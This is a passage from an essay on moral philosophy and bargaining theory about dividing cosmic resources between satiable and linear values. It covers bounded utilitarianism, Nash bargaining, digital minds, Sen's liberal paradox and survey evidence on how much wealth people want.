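Philosophers also disagree about whether goodness itself has a limit, regardless of what people want. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple formula for a theory on which it does, bounded total utilitarianism: *V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ). Each *v* is one person's wellbeing, with zero for people who never exist, and *f* is a function that always rises but never passes some limit. Because *f* always rises, this theory ranks futures exactly as ordinary total utilitarianism does when their outcomes are certain, and the two theories can differ only when there is some risk.

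The intuitive argument for a ceiling starts from the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks whether any future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Most people would probably say no. But on a linear view, the gamble is clearly worth taking. A civilization from Earth could reach about 10²² stars, while the utopia in Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of the choice stays in one solar system. If both made equally good use of each star, even a 0.001% chance of the larger future would be about 10¹⁷ times better than the guaranteed utopia.

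Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of enormous value is better than the certainty of something very good. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected prize is infinite. Anyone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play.

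Diminishing returns can make the game's value finite when the prizes are in dollars. If every doubling of a player's money is worth the same to them, and they have no other wealth, the game is worth only $4. But *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online post, points out that the value becomes infinite again if the prizes are in units of value instead. A ceiling on value solves both versions. If no prize can be worth more than 1,000 units, for example, the game is worth just under 11 units.

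One reason to prefer a ceiling on value to a logarithm is that a ceiling avoids both fanaticism and the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a utopia. Forethought's newsletter has presented a theory called the Saturation View, on which total achievable value has an upper limit. A reader asked why the theory needed a hard limit when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. The reader accepted that a limit avoids both problems and noted that a logarithm still leads to the repugnant conclusion, though the population might have to be far larger.

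Bounded total utilitarianism puts a ceiling on total value, but it still implies the repugnant conclusion because it ranks futures by total wellbeing when their outcomes are certain. A ceiling can help if it applies separately to different kinds of life, so that barely happy lives can never add up to as much as a utopia.

### The case against

If value has a ceiling, the good an action does depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. One might then need to know, to decide what to do today, how well people lived in ancient societies or whether there are happy aliens in distant galaxies. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this absurd. Linear views avoid the problem because each region of space and time adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere.

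Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe is much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. If it contains many civilizations, humanity can change its total value only very slightly, and a very short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. So people who believe in such a ceiling should act much as if value were linear.

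But this depends on the curve. With 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*), value elsewhere in the universe shrinks everything humanity could add by the same factor, so the curve keeps its shape. Suppose *k* is one galaxy and there are already 1,000 flourishing galaxies elsewhere. Everything humanity could add would be worth e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the ceiling, but 99% of that would still come from the first 4.6 galaxies. The hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* uses as its example of a bounded function, behaves almost the same way. The argument therefore works only if the curve approaches its ceiling more slowly or the ceiling is very high compared with what humanity can do. Someone who rejects both conditions can still have satiable values, but has to accept that it hardly matters whether humanity has a future.

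Another approach is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes and ignore the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this can favour an option that gives worse odds of a good universe. For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 11 points of value, and humanity's contribution counts for at most 10. Plan A adds 10 points either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 21. Plan B adds 22 points if the rest of the universe is empty and nothing otherwise, so the universe ends up with 22 or 11. Plan B's better outcome beats Plan A's (22 against 21), and so does its worse outcome (11 against 10). But Plan A still ranks higher, because its contribution always counts for 10, while Plan B's is equally likely to count for 10 or 0, an average of 5.

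A wonderful society made ten times larger may be far less than ten times better, but it is hard to believe that suffering works the same way. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can let this future happen, or use a technology that will either prevent it by painlessly ending civilization or make it ten times larger. If the larger future would be ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of that outcome is below 10%. The paper finds this fairly plausible and concludes that badness has no limit.

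Suppose goodness has an upper limit but badness does not, and a common-sense utopia around one star is already close to that limit. A future that devoted all 10²² stars to suffering could then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. Most people would reject the combination of limited goodness and unlimited badness for this reason, though someone who gives great weight to suffering might accept part of the conclusion.

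Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if few do. They think the only easygoing views with an upper limit on value are those that set a low limit on the difference humanity makes and subtract bads from goods before applying it. They find these views implausible. But their objections concern which moral view is correct, while a trade depends on which views people hold, so a group can still be content with one galaxy even if its moral theory is mistaken.

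### Being unsure about the ceiling

If someone is unsure whether value has a ceiling, how satiable they are depends on how they compare the different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views, one without a ceiling and two with one. On all three, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of 0.53. A person who used these averages would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia only for a gamble with at least about a 54% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise.

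The result is very different if the three views instead agree on how much better the common-sense utopia is than extinction. If that difference is 1 point on every view, the best future is worth 10,000 points on the view without a ceiling and 1.25 points on each of the two views with one, or about 3,334 points on average. The same person should then give up the utopia for just a 0.03% chance of the best future.

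Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first method is implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the first method, someone who learned this would have had to give the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight when comparing options of a familiar size. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a firm conclusion, but the methods they find more plausible give that view more influence over choices between good futures.

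*Beyond Existential Risk* warns against letting the view with the highest stakes dominate, though it is discussing a different question, how much better the best uses of resources are than most others. Someone who gives extra weight to the possibility that the best uses are a thousand times better should give even more to the possibility that they are a hundred thousand times better, unless the second possibility seems at least a hundred times less likely. The same reasoning applies to ten billion times better, and to any larger number. Extreme theories can then dominate a decision however unlikely they are, which is the kind of fanaticism that a ceiling on value was supposed to prevent.

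## Dividing cosmic resources between satiable and linear values

Leaving the Milky Way to the majority and every other galaxy to the total utilitarians is one case of a more general argument:

1. The resources that a civilization from Earth could reach are enormous.
2. Some people have satiable values, and a tiny share of those resources would satisfy them almost fully.
3. Other people have linear values and want as much as they can get.
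4. The people with linear values lose almost nothing by leaving the others that tiny share.
5. So a single division can give both sides nearly everything they want.

This shows that a good division exists, but the two sides still have to choose it. Economists often model the outcome of a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It multiplies the parties' gains over their default points and picks the division with the largest product. Doubling all of one party's scores would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, so the method needs no common scale for the parties' values.

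Suppose there is one unit of resources, and both parties get nothing if the talks fail. One party's value rises in proportion to its share until it is fully satisfied at a small share *s*. If it gets a share *x* below *s*, it has *x*/*s* of its achievable value and the linear party has 1 − *x*. The product of the two is *x*(1 − *x*)/*s*, which rises until *x* reaches one half. If *s* is less than a half, the product is therefore largest when *x* equals *s*, since a larger share would reduce the linear party's value without benefiting the satiable party. The satiable party then gets 100% of its achievable value and the linear party gets 1 − *s*. If both parties are linear, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at one half, so each gets 50%.

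The table shows the results of this method for the five curves from the previous section. In each case, a party with one of these curves divides 10 billion galaxies with a linear party, and *T* and *k* are again one galaxy.

| Curve | Galaxies this party gets | Its share of achievable value | The linear party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 100% | almost 100% |
| Saturating curve | 23 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
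| Logarithm | 480 million | 87% | 95% |
| Square root | 3.3 billion | 58% | 67% |
| Straight line | 5 billion | 50% | 50% |

The result for satiable values doesn't depend much on Nash's rule. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. If one party has a threshold at *s* and the other is linear, each gets 1/(1 + *s*) of its maximum, which is about 99.99% if *s* is one ten-thousandth.

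The parties also do not have to be equally strong. A common variant of Nash's rule raises each party's gain to a power equal to its bargaining strength, with the two strengths adding up to 1. Two linear parties then divide the resources in proportion to their strength, but a satiable party gets everything it wants as long as its strength is at least *s*. For example, a satiable party that wants one ten-thousandth of the resources needs only one ten-thousandth of the bargaining strength to get them.

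The default point can matter much more. If a person with the formula min(*x*, 1) + *x*/10¹² from the previous section bargains with a linear party before either owns anything, the Nash solution gives the person one galaxy. But if each already owns a galaxy, the person can gain only from the linear second term, and the Nash solution gives the person half of what is left. People like this might be easy to satisfy if the bargaining happened now, but very hard to satisfy once they were rich. Forethought makes the same point about timing in *Convergence and Compromise*.

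### Humans and digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a future that humans share with "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing out of the same resources than any human can. Conscious software might qualify because it could think thousands of times faster than a brain, it would need no food or housing, and its designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for the digital minds would support 120 times as many months of life.

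"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies. Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans, policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, according to the paper, C may also be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. While nobody knows which side will prevail, it therefore seems attractive to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. If each side gets nothing from the other's favourite policy, humans should turn down C only if they have at least a 90% chance of getting A, and utilitarians only if they have more than a 99.99% chance of getting B. Those chances add up to more than 100%, so at most one side can have good enough odds to turn down C.

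The utilitarians' 99.99% follows from the linearity of their values, but the humans' 90% needs an argument. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never give one. Presumably they think that extra resources do little for people who already live extremely well. But Bostrom had suggested earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, that people in such a world might find new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high wellbeing. The critique accepts that the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since both claims are tentative.

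How much this matters depends on the curve. If there are 10 billion galaxies, 0.01% is a million, far more than enough for values that have a threshold at one galaxy or saturate around there. On a logarithmic curve that starts to bend at one galaxy, a million galaxies give only 60% of the achievable value, or 81% if the curve starts to bend at one star. Shulman and Bostrom's figure therefore looks optimistic for logarithmic values. Still, humans who expected only 60% from C should prefer it to a coin toss between A and B.

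The critique also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating how efficiently each digital mind uses resources with how many digital minds there will be. A large population can produce a lot of total wellbeing even if each mind uses resources inefficiently. This is a fair complaint about the definition of a super-beneficiary, but it doesn't undermine the compromise, because a total utilitarian who gives up 0.01% of the resources loses about 0.01% of the value, whatever the total is.

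In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) find it plausible that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the accessible resources. For eight billion people, this adds up to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what humans get under policy C. Even so, if 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are within reach, as Bostrom and colleagues estimated, each person would get between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. With less confidence, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%. A 10% share would take away a tenth of what total utilitarians want, which they could hardly call negligible.

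### People with nothing to offer

A bargain gives nothing to people who have no bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom admit that weighting people's interests by their power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and offers no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable.

Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to include such people anyway. They imagine a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If other people build a superintelligent machine, she is exposed to the danger too, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if it goes well.

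Her share could be a very small part of the total. Suppose a state becomes so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether the state gives 0.1% or nothing then matters enormously, far more than whether it gives 1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They think that in a world that rich, preventing a complete absence of altruism is more important than raising the average amount. Two ways to prevent it are to spread influence among many groups with different values and to make sure that any extremely powerful group is at least slightly generous.

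They also appeal to moral uncertainty. A powerful group that is unsure which values are correct can satisfy every plausible one that needs few resources and still have almost everything left for the values it thinks are most likely to be correct. Whether it does so depends on how it handles its uncertainty. If it acts only on the theory it finds most probable, and is 51% confident in a linear one, it will leave nothing for the others.

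### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay from 2025, describes how space might be divided into shells around the Earth. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. In the innermost shell, people drive to school and hold ordinary jobs, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. People live for centuries in the next shells, replace their bodies with machines further out, and live in simulations beyond that. The outermost shells contain whatever best serves the exotic values, which might be vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria or something that isn't conscious at all.

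In the essay's bargaining example, the mundane side scores 100 points for all the nearby resources and 1 point for all the distant ones, and the exotic side scores the reverse. If they split both kinds evenly, each gets 50.5 points. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. Neither side's values are satiable in this example, so the gain comes entirely from their wanting resources in different places. It would remain even if people's mundane values turned out to be linear, provided they still cared mostly about the area around Earth.

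The author estimates the probability of the whole outcome at only about 5%, by multiplying four guesses: 75% that resources will go to whoever cares about them most, 50% that both kinds of values will have comparable influence, 45% that the people who hold them will still want different resources, and 30% that the arrangement will last.

One critic replied that the essay described the shells in great detail but was very vague about how anyone would arrive at them. The author accepted that the reasoning had started from a desirable future and worked backwards. The weakest step is the essay's claim that even a war would tend to produce the same division, because each side would exhaust its forces defending the resources it cared about most. The critic expected the winner of a war to take everything. That seems more plausible if one side wins decisively, since an exotic side that had destroyed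 its opponents' forces could take the Earth with little extra effort.

### When small shares add up

A group that wants one galaxy in total needs only a tiny share of cosmic resources, but it may need a large share if each member wants a galaxy. If 10 billion people each want one, they need half of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think are within reach. That leaves the linear side with 50%, no more than it would get against another linear party.

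If there are other civilizations, humanity may not control enough galaxies to give each person one. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting aliens. Even with 30 million, 10 billion people would get only 0.3% of a galaxy each. That is still about 300 million stars per person, which would satisfy most wishes for a comfortable life.

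Once resources are scarce, the division also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose that 10 billion people each want three galaxies, and there are 20 billion galaxies to share with one linear party. If the people bargain as a single group, the Nash solution gives half the galaxies to each side, so each person gets one. If they bargain separately, each person gets about two galaxies, and so does the linear party.

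Population growth causes a similar problem more gradually, because a group of satiable individuals is insatiable if it keeps growing. Ten billion people who want one star each need only a tenth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. But if their number grows by 1% a year and each newcomer wants a star too, they will need all the stars in 10 billion galaxies after about 2,500 years, long before anyone could reach most of them. A population of digital minds that copied itself once a year would need that many in 37 years. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such growth would make claims to public support "effectively insatiable". An equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it would pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

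The linear side can protect itself by offering a fixed territory instead of promising to provide for everyone in the other group, however many there are. If the group receives one galaxy for good and has to support its descendants from it, the linear side never has to give up more, but the group has to manage its own growth. At 1% a year, 10 billion people who start with ten stars each will be down to one star each in about 230 years. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind could be required to set aside enough to support it first. Shulman and Bostrom also mention quotas. Such rules would keep the group from outgrowing its galaxy, but they would restrict the freedom to have children, which many people with otherwise modest wants value highly.

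### Objecting to what others do

So far, each party has cared only about its own share. Suppose instead that each gains 1 point if it uses all the resources and loses *h* points if the other party does, with smaller shares counting proportionally. A party with a share *x* then scores *x* − *h*(1 − *x*). If each party dislikes the other's plans half as much as it likes its own, *h* is 0.5, and an even split gives each only 0.25. The two scores add up to 1 − *h*, so if *h* is more than 1, at least one score is negative, and there is no way to divide all the resources that both parties would prefer to leaving them unused.

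A satiable group can also become insatiable if it objects to how the other side would use its share. Such a group might be content with one galaxy of its own, but think that filling the rest of space with what the linear side wants would be ten times as bad as its own utopia is good. Under the usual division, where it gets one galaxy and the linear side gets the rest, the outcome is worth 1 − 10 = −9 to the group. It would need 90% of the galaxies just to get back to zero, and it would use nearly all of them only to keep the other side out.

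The critic of *Stratified Utopia* raised this problem with the example of one person who sees the natural world as full of suffering and another who thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. Each regards the other's utopia as worse than nothing. The author replied that such conflicts are possible but uncommon. People who care about suffering in nature tend to care about the total amount, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. The author had no good answer for someone who cared only about ridding the Earth of suffering, but thought this view was rare. The author thought disputes over holy places were more common. For example, some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if it replaced the Al-Aqsa Mosque.

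The reply may settle the argument over the Earth, but it makes the argument over distant galaxies worse. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible has most to fear from the places with the most resources, and the usual division gives those places to the linear side. They could accept this if the linear side created only happiness there, but if it wanted vast wild ecosystems or ran simulations with miserable inhabitants, they would have given up the right to interfere in almost all of space.

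### Sen's liberal paradox

Territory works like a personal right because it lets the owner decide what happens there, whatever others think. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does.

His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) describes their preferences. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

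If each person may decide what he reads, then it is better for Lewd to read the book than for nobody to read it, because that choice is up to Lewd. It is also better for nobody to read it than for Prude to read it, because that choice is up to Prude. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

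The same thing can happen with galaxies. Suppose the deep ecologists in Tomasik's example want to recreate one large wild ecosystem, and the animal welfarists would rather it didn't exist. If it has to exist, the welfarists would prefer to host it themselves so that they can treat the injured animals. The ecologists would also prefer this, because they hope the welfarists will come to love the ecosystem. If each side has its own galaxy and does as it likes there, the ecologists will build the ecosystem and the welfarists won't. Both sides will have acted within their rights, but both will consider the outcome worse than having the ecosystem in the welfarists' galaxy.

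They could fix this with a contract. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that Prude and Lewd would likewise agree that Prude should read the book, though Sen considered this an illiberal result. It certainly would be if a planner forced it on them, because Prude would have to read a book he hates and Lewd would not be allowed to read a book he wants. It is harder to object if both freely agree to it. But the contract needs enforcement, because once the ecologists have given up their own plans, the welfarists would do better by quietly closing the ecosystem down.

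*The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, a paper on a related idea of freedom, describes Sen's result as a clash between personal freedom, the Pareto principle, and the requirement that a social rule work for any preferences people might have. One standard way out is to consider only some kinds of preferences. The division argument does this implicitly, because it works smoothly only for people who don't mind what happens in other people's galaxies. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can still arise when people describe and understand the world in different ways, so seeing the same events differently would not be enough to avoid it.

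### What side agreements could do

The easiest case is when suffering is only a by-product. Suppose the linear side's most productive method causes some suffering, and a method that causes none is 5% less productive. If the two sides bargain before anyone owns anything, a ban on the harmful method leaves the objectors with all of their value and the linear side with 95%, for a Nash product of 0.95. Without the ban, the linear side gets 100% and the objectors lose some fraction *d* of their value, so the product is 1 − *d*. The Nash solution therefore includes the ban if the objectors would otherwise lose more than about 5% of what they care about.

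If the linear side already owns its galaxies, it will want compensation for the ban. The ban is as bad for it as losing 500 million of 10 billion galaxies, and people who have settled for one galaxy don't have enough to make up for that. They should therefore ask for the ban as part of the original division, while their consent still has bargaining value. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Humans can flourish without anyone creating extremely bad lives, and many moral views give high priority to preventing such lives, so a policy with broad support would limit the mass production of misery, even if humans had to give something up.

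Someone would have to check that people kept to these limits, since an owner could create and mistreat digital minds inside a private computer without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports only whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything else. All sides could read its source code in advance. They also describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce a permanent agreement, which two distrustful parties could design together. Joint design would fail if one party could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. But a treaty bot could travel with the settlers, which would get around Tomasik's worry that nobody on Earth could readily check on a distant region.

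Such inspections are hard to reconcile with the "firewalls" that *Stratified Utopia* proposes, which would stop people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones so that ordinary life wouldn't seem trivial by comparison. Firewalls might comfort people who would be upset to hear about strange minds in distant galaxies. But people who want the suffering not to happen would gain nothing from them, and couldn't check whether the other side had kept its word.

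If the suffering is part of what one side wants, as it is for ecologists who value predation, a ban would take away what that side values. The parties would have to look for a partial compromise like the one Tomasik describes, or compensate one side for giving up its plans. Bostrom and Shulman say we should also try to keep such conflicts from multiplying by preferring to create new minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

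Rules that bind everyone also put minorities at risk. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban something they don't especially value even if a minority values it highly. Suppose 60% of people find the utilitarians' galaxies of bliss slightly distasteful and would lose 1% of their own value by allowing them. They could vote to ban the galaxies and lose nothing. A Nash bargain between the two groups would allow the galaxies, because the product of the groups' utilities is about 0.99 with them and close to zero without them.

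## Whether human values would stay satiable under extreme wealth

Giving a satiable group a galaxy settles its claims only if the group still wants no more once it owns the galaxy. Nobody has ever been nearly that rich, so we have to ask how people's wants would change if they were.

On the hopeful view, spending on one's own comfort has steeply diminishing returns, while lifting the thousandth family out of poverty matters about as much as lifting the first. People who are rich enough should therefore spend every further dollar on others, as with the quasilinear utility discussed earlier. Forethought expects the people who make decisions after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. With that much money, even someone with a weak preference for doing good would spend nearly all of it on doing good.

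Suppose a person gets value *u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* from spending *x* dollars on comfort and *y* dollars on something they always want more of. This formula is adapted from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which also includes a term for goods that everyone values. An extra dollar spent on comfort adds 1/(2√*x*), which is 0.05 when *x* is 100 and 0.025 when *x* is 400. An extra dollar spent on the other good always adds 0.025. The person therefore spends their first $400 on comfort and every later dollar on the other good. With $10,000, they spend 4% on comfort, and with $10 million, 0.004%.

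### The want that fills up last

In the original, *y* stands for simulations of oneself, and nothing in the formula requires it to be something generous. The argument shows that very rich people will spend most of their money on whichever of their wants is satisfied most slowly, which may have nothing to do with helping anyone. In Forethought's examples, someone might think 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. Others might serve an ideology or religion that can always use more resources, without asking whether it is correct.

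A wish for rank is different because more wealth for everyone doesn't satisfy it. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other, at least one will fail, however many galaxies there are. The wish can be satisfied with few resources only if people compare themselves with a small circle or measure success differently from one another.

Forethought concludes that altruistic ends will probably get a larger share of resources than they do today, but it doesn't think the argument gives strong reason to expect that share to be a majority.

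### What the very rich do with their money

Today's billionaires already have more than they could easily spend on themselves, so if the hopeful argument is right, they would probably give most of the rest away. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, this would bring in $800 billion a year, which they could give away without reducing their fortunes. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

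The $50 billion is a rough figure, which Forethought explains in a footnote. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave at the same rate as the rest of the group, they gave a little under $50 billion.

The income is also notional, and billionaires probably reinvest most of it. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20% to 50% of what they actually spend. On these figures, they spend $50 billion to $200 billion a year on themselves and save $550 billion to $700 billion. What they eventually do with those savings could matter far more than what they give now.

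Forbes measures lifetime giving by dividing what each person has given so far by the sum of those gifts and their current net worth. By this measure, the 400 richest Americans had given less than 6% in 2023 (ThinkAdvisor, 2023). They had given 5% in 2024 and 4.6% in 2025, according to an article reprinted by Graphic Online. The share who had given less than 1% rose from about a third in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2024) to 40% in 2025.

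Very rich people vary widely in how much of their wealth they give away. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) lists Forbes figures in which Warren Buffett has given 32% of his fortune. None of the other ten people at the top of the list has given as much as 5%, and Elon Musk, with $780 billion, has given 0.06%.

The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts the lifetime gifts of the top 25 donors at $275 billion, up $34 billion in a year, but this was only 14% of their wealth, the lowest percentage since 2021. A falling percentage doesn't necessarily mean that rich people have become less generous, because a rise in share prices lowers it even if giving stays the same.

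Annual totals avoid this problem, and they haven't grown much either. The 50 largest American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, according to Independent Tribune's *TOP 50 DONORS*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tracking a quarter century of giving* puts the top 50's total for 2001 at $22.5 billion after adjusting for inflation. But such lists miss a lot of giving. The 2025 list leaves out MacKenzie Scott, according to Fortune (2026), and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2024’s Top Donors* (2025) says that some billionaires give anonymously or only in certain years.

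All this counts against the idea that wealth alone quickly turns people into philanthropists. It fits better with another model Forethought considers, in which people spend a fixed fraction of their money on others, regardless of how much they have or how much good each dollar does. For example, people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought.

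Someone might behave this way if their selfish and altruistic sides bargained over each budget. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows that if both sides value money along power curves, such as square roots, the Nash bargaining solution divides it in the same proportion at every level of wealth. If the selfish side is logarithmic and the altruistic side is linear, the selfish share falls slowly as wealth grows. With the curve ln(1 + *x*), the selfish share is about 16% of a budget of 1,000 units, 8% of a million and 4% of a trillion.

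Spending patterns can't show whether a person's values are satiable. Someone who values *x*^0.94 · *y*^0.06, where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on others, spends 94% on themselves and 6% on others, and doubling their wealth doubles the value they get. Someone who values the logarithm of this formula divides their spending the same way but gets strongly diminishing returns from wealth. To tell the two apart, we would have to see how they choose between gambles.

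### How much people say they want

A more direct approach is to ask people how much would be enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". According to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*, people chose from eight lottery prizes, ranging from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same odds. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

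*Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, by Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel, reports five studies with 1,504 participants in total. People imagined winning lotteries of various sizes and said how happy they expected to be. Expected happiness was highest at around £10 million and lower for larger wins.

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain says some economists were unconvinced and referred him to Richard Easterlin's work on an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. The survey asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise with income, so people always want about two more goods than they have.

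Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want. Bain replied that Easterlin had used the same list, and that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money. But the objection still seems right. Someone who owns all ten goods has no unfulfilled wants on this measure, whatever else they would like, so the list can't show that wants are satiable any more than it can show that they aren't. (The only account of this exchange is Bain's own, and he had not managed to publish the reanalysis in a journal.)

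The lottery survey has a different weakness. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* points out that the survey didn't separate selfish aims from altruistic ones, so some of the people who chose $100 billion may have wanted to give it away. The modest answers are also harder to interpret, because anyone with even a slight wish to help others should have taken the largest prize, kept $10 million and donated the rest. If most people really would turn down the extra money, they are satiable, but they also lack the weak altruism that the hopeful argument relies on. More likely, they were thinking only about their own lives, in which case their answers show how much money they want for themselves, but not what they would do with a surplus.

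None of this evidence comes from people with cosmic wealth. A galaxy of 100 billion stars, valued at a dollar per star, would be worth only as much as the survey's top prize. What money can buy matters even more than the amount. A billionaire today can't buy a thousand more years of life, a copy of themselves or a planet, so $10 million may seem enough partly because a larger sum would buy little that $10 million can't. Conversely, billionaires who hold on to their money now may lose interest in it once nobody needs a fortune to control a company or protect their family.

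### Who ends up owning the most

Averages also matter less if some people come to own far more than others. In Bain and Bongiorno's survey, people with unlimited wants tended to value power and success, which may make them more likely to seek positions where they could satisfy those wants. Two economic effects could also shift resources toward them, even if nobody's values change.

Patient people save more, which can make them much richer over time. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, and one spends 4% of theirs each year while the other spends 1%. The patient person will be about 19 times richer after a century and over two million times richer after 500 years. Forethought notes that impartial altruists have a reason to be patient, since saving lets them help more people later, and they might have more children for similar reasons. But someone who wants to build shrines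 for as long as possible has just as much reason to save. A patient person with satiable values can stop saving once they are sure of having enough, so over long periods this effect favours patient people with linear values.

If the important decisions about space happen soon, savings won't have time to grow this much, but trade could work faster. To someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, a galaxy they can't use for 1,000 years is worth about 1/23,000 of one they can use today. They might sell their claim to the later galaxy for very little to someone who doesn't discount the future.

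People also differ in how they feel about risk. Forethought expects people whose values have diminishing returns to sell most of what they own to people with linear values, because claims to much of space are risky. For example, aliens may already have settled a distant region. Suppose someone who wants just one galaxy owns a claim to 1,000 distant ones, with a 50% chance that the whole region is already occupied. The claim gives them an even chance of getting everything they want, so they should swap it for one nearby galaxy that is certainly free. To a linear buyer, the claim is worth 500 galaxies. An owner with a square root curve would want at least 250 certain galaxies for it, so both sides would gain from a trade anywhere between 250 and 500.

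Nobody loses from these sales, which work much like leaving the Milky Way to the majority. But they could give linear buyers nearly all of space, even if only a small minority of people had linear values to begin with. What happens to most galaxies would then depend on what that minority wanted.

### Bargaining before people are comfortable

People can be harder to satisfy once they are rich, as with the person in the previous section who already owned a galaxy. How much harder depends on how strong their linear wants are and how much there is to divide. For example, suppose someone with the formula √*x* + 0.025*y* bargains with a linear party over $1,200. If neither has anything yet, the Nash solution gives the person $400, all of which they spend on comfort, and the linear party $800. But if the person has already secured $400, each further dollar is worth a constant 0.025 points to them.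 The two then split the remaining $800 evenly, so the person ends up with $800 and the linear party with $400.

| Total money | Person's position before the bargain | Person's final total | Linear party's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | Has nothing | $400 | $800 |
| $1,200 | Already has $400 | $800 | $400 |
| $10,000 | Has nothing | $4,800 | $5,200 |
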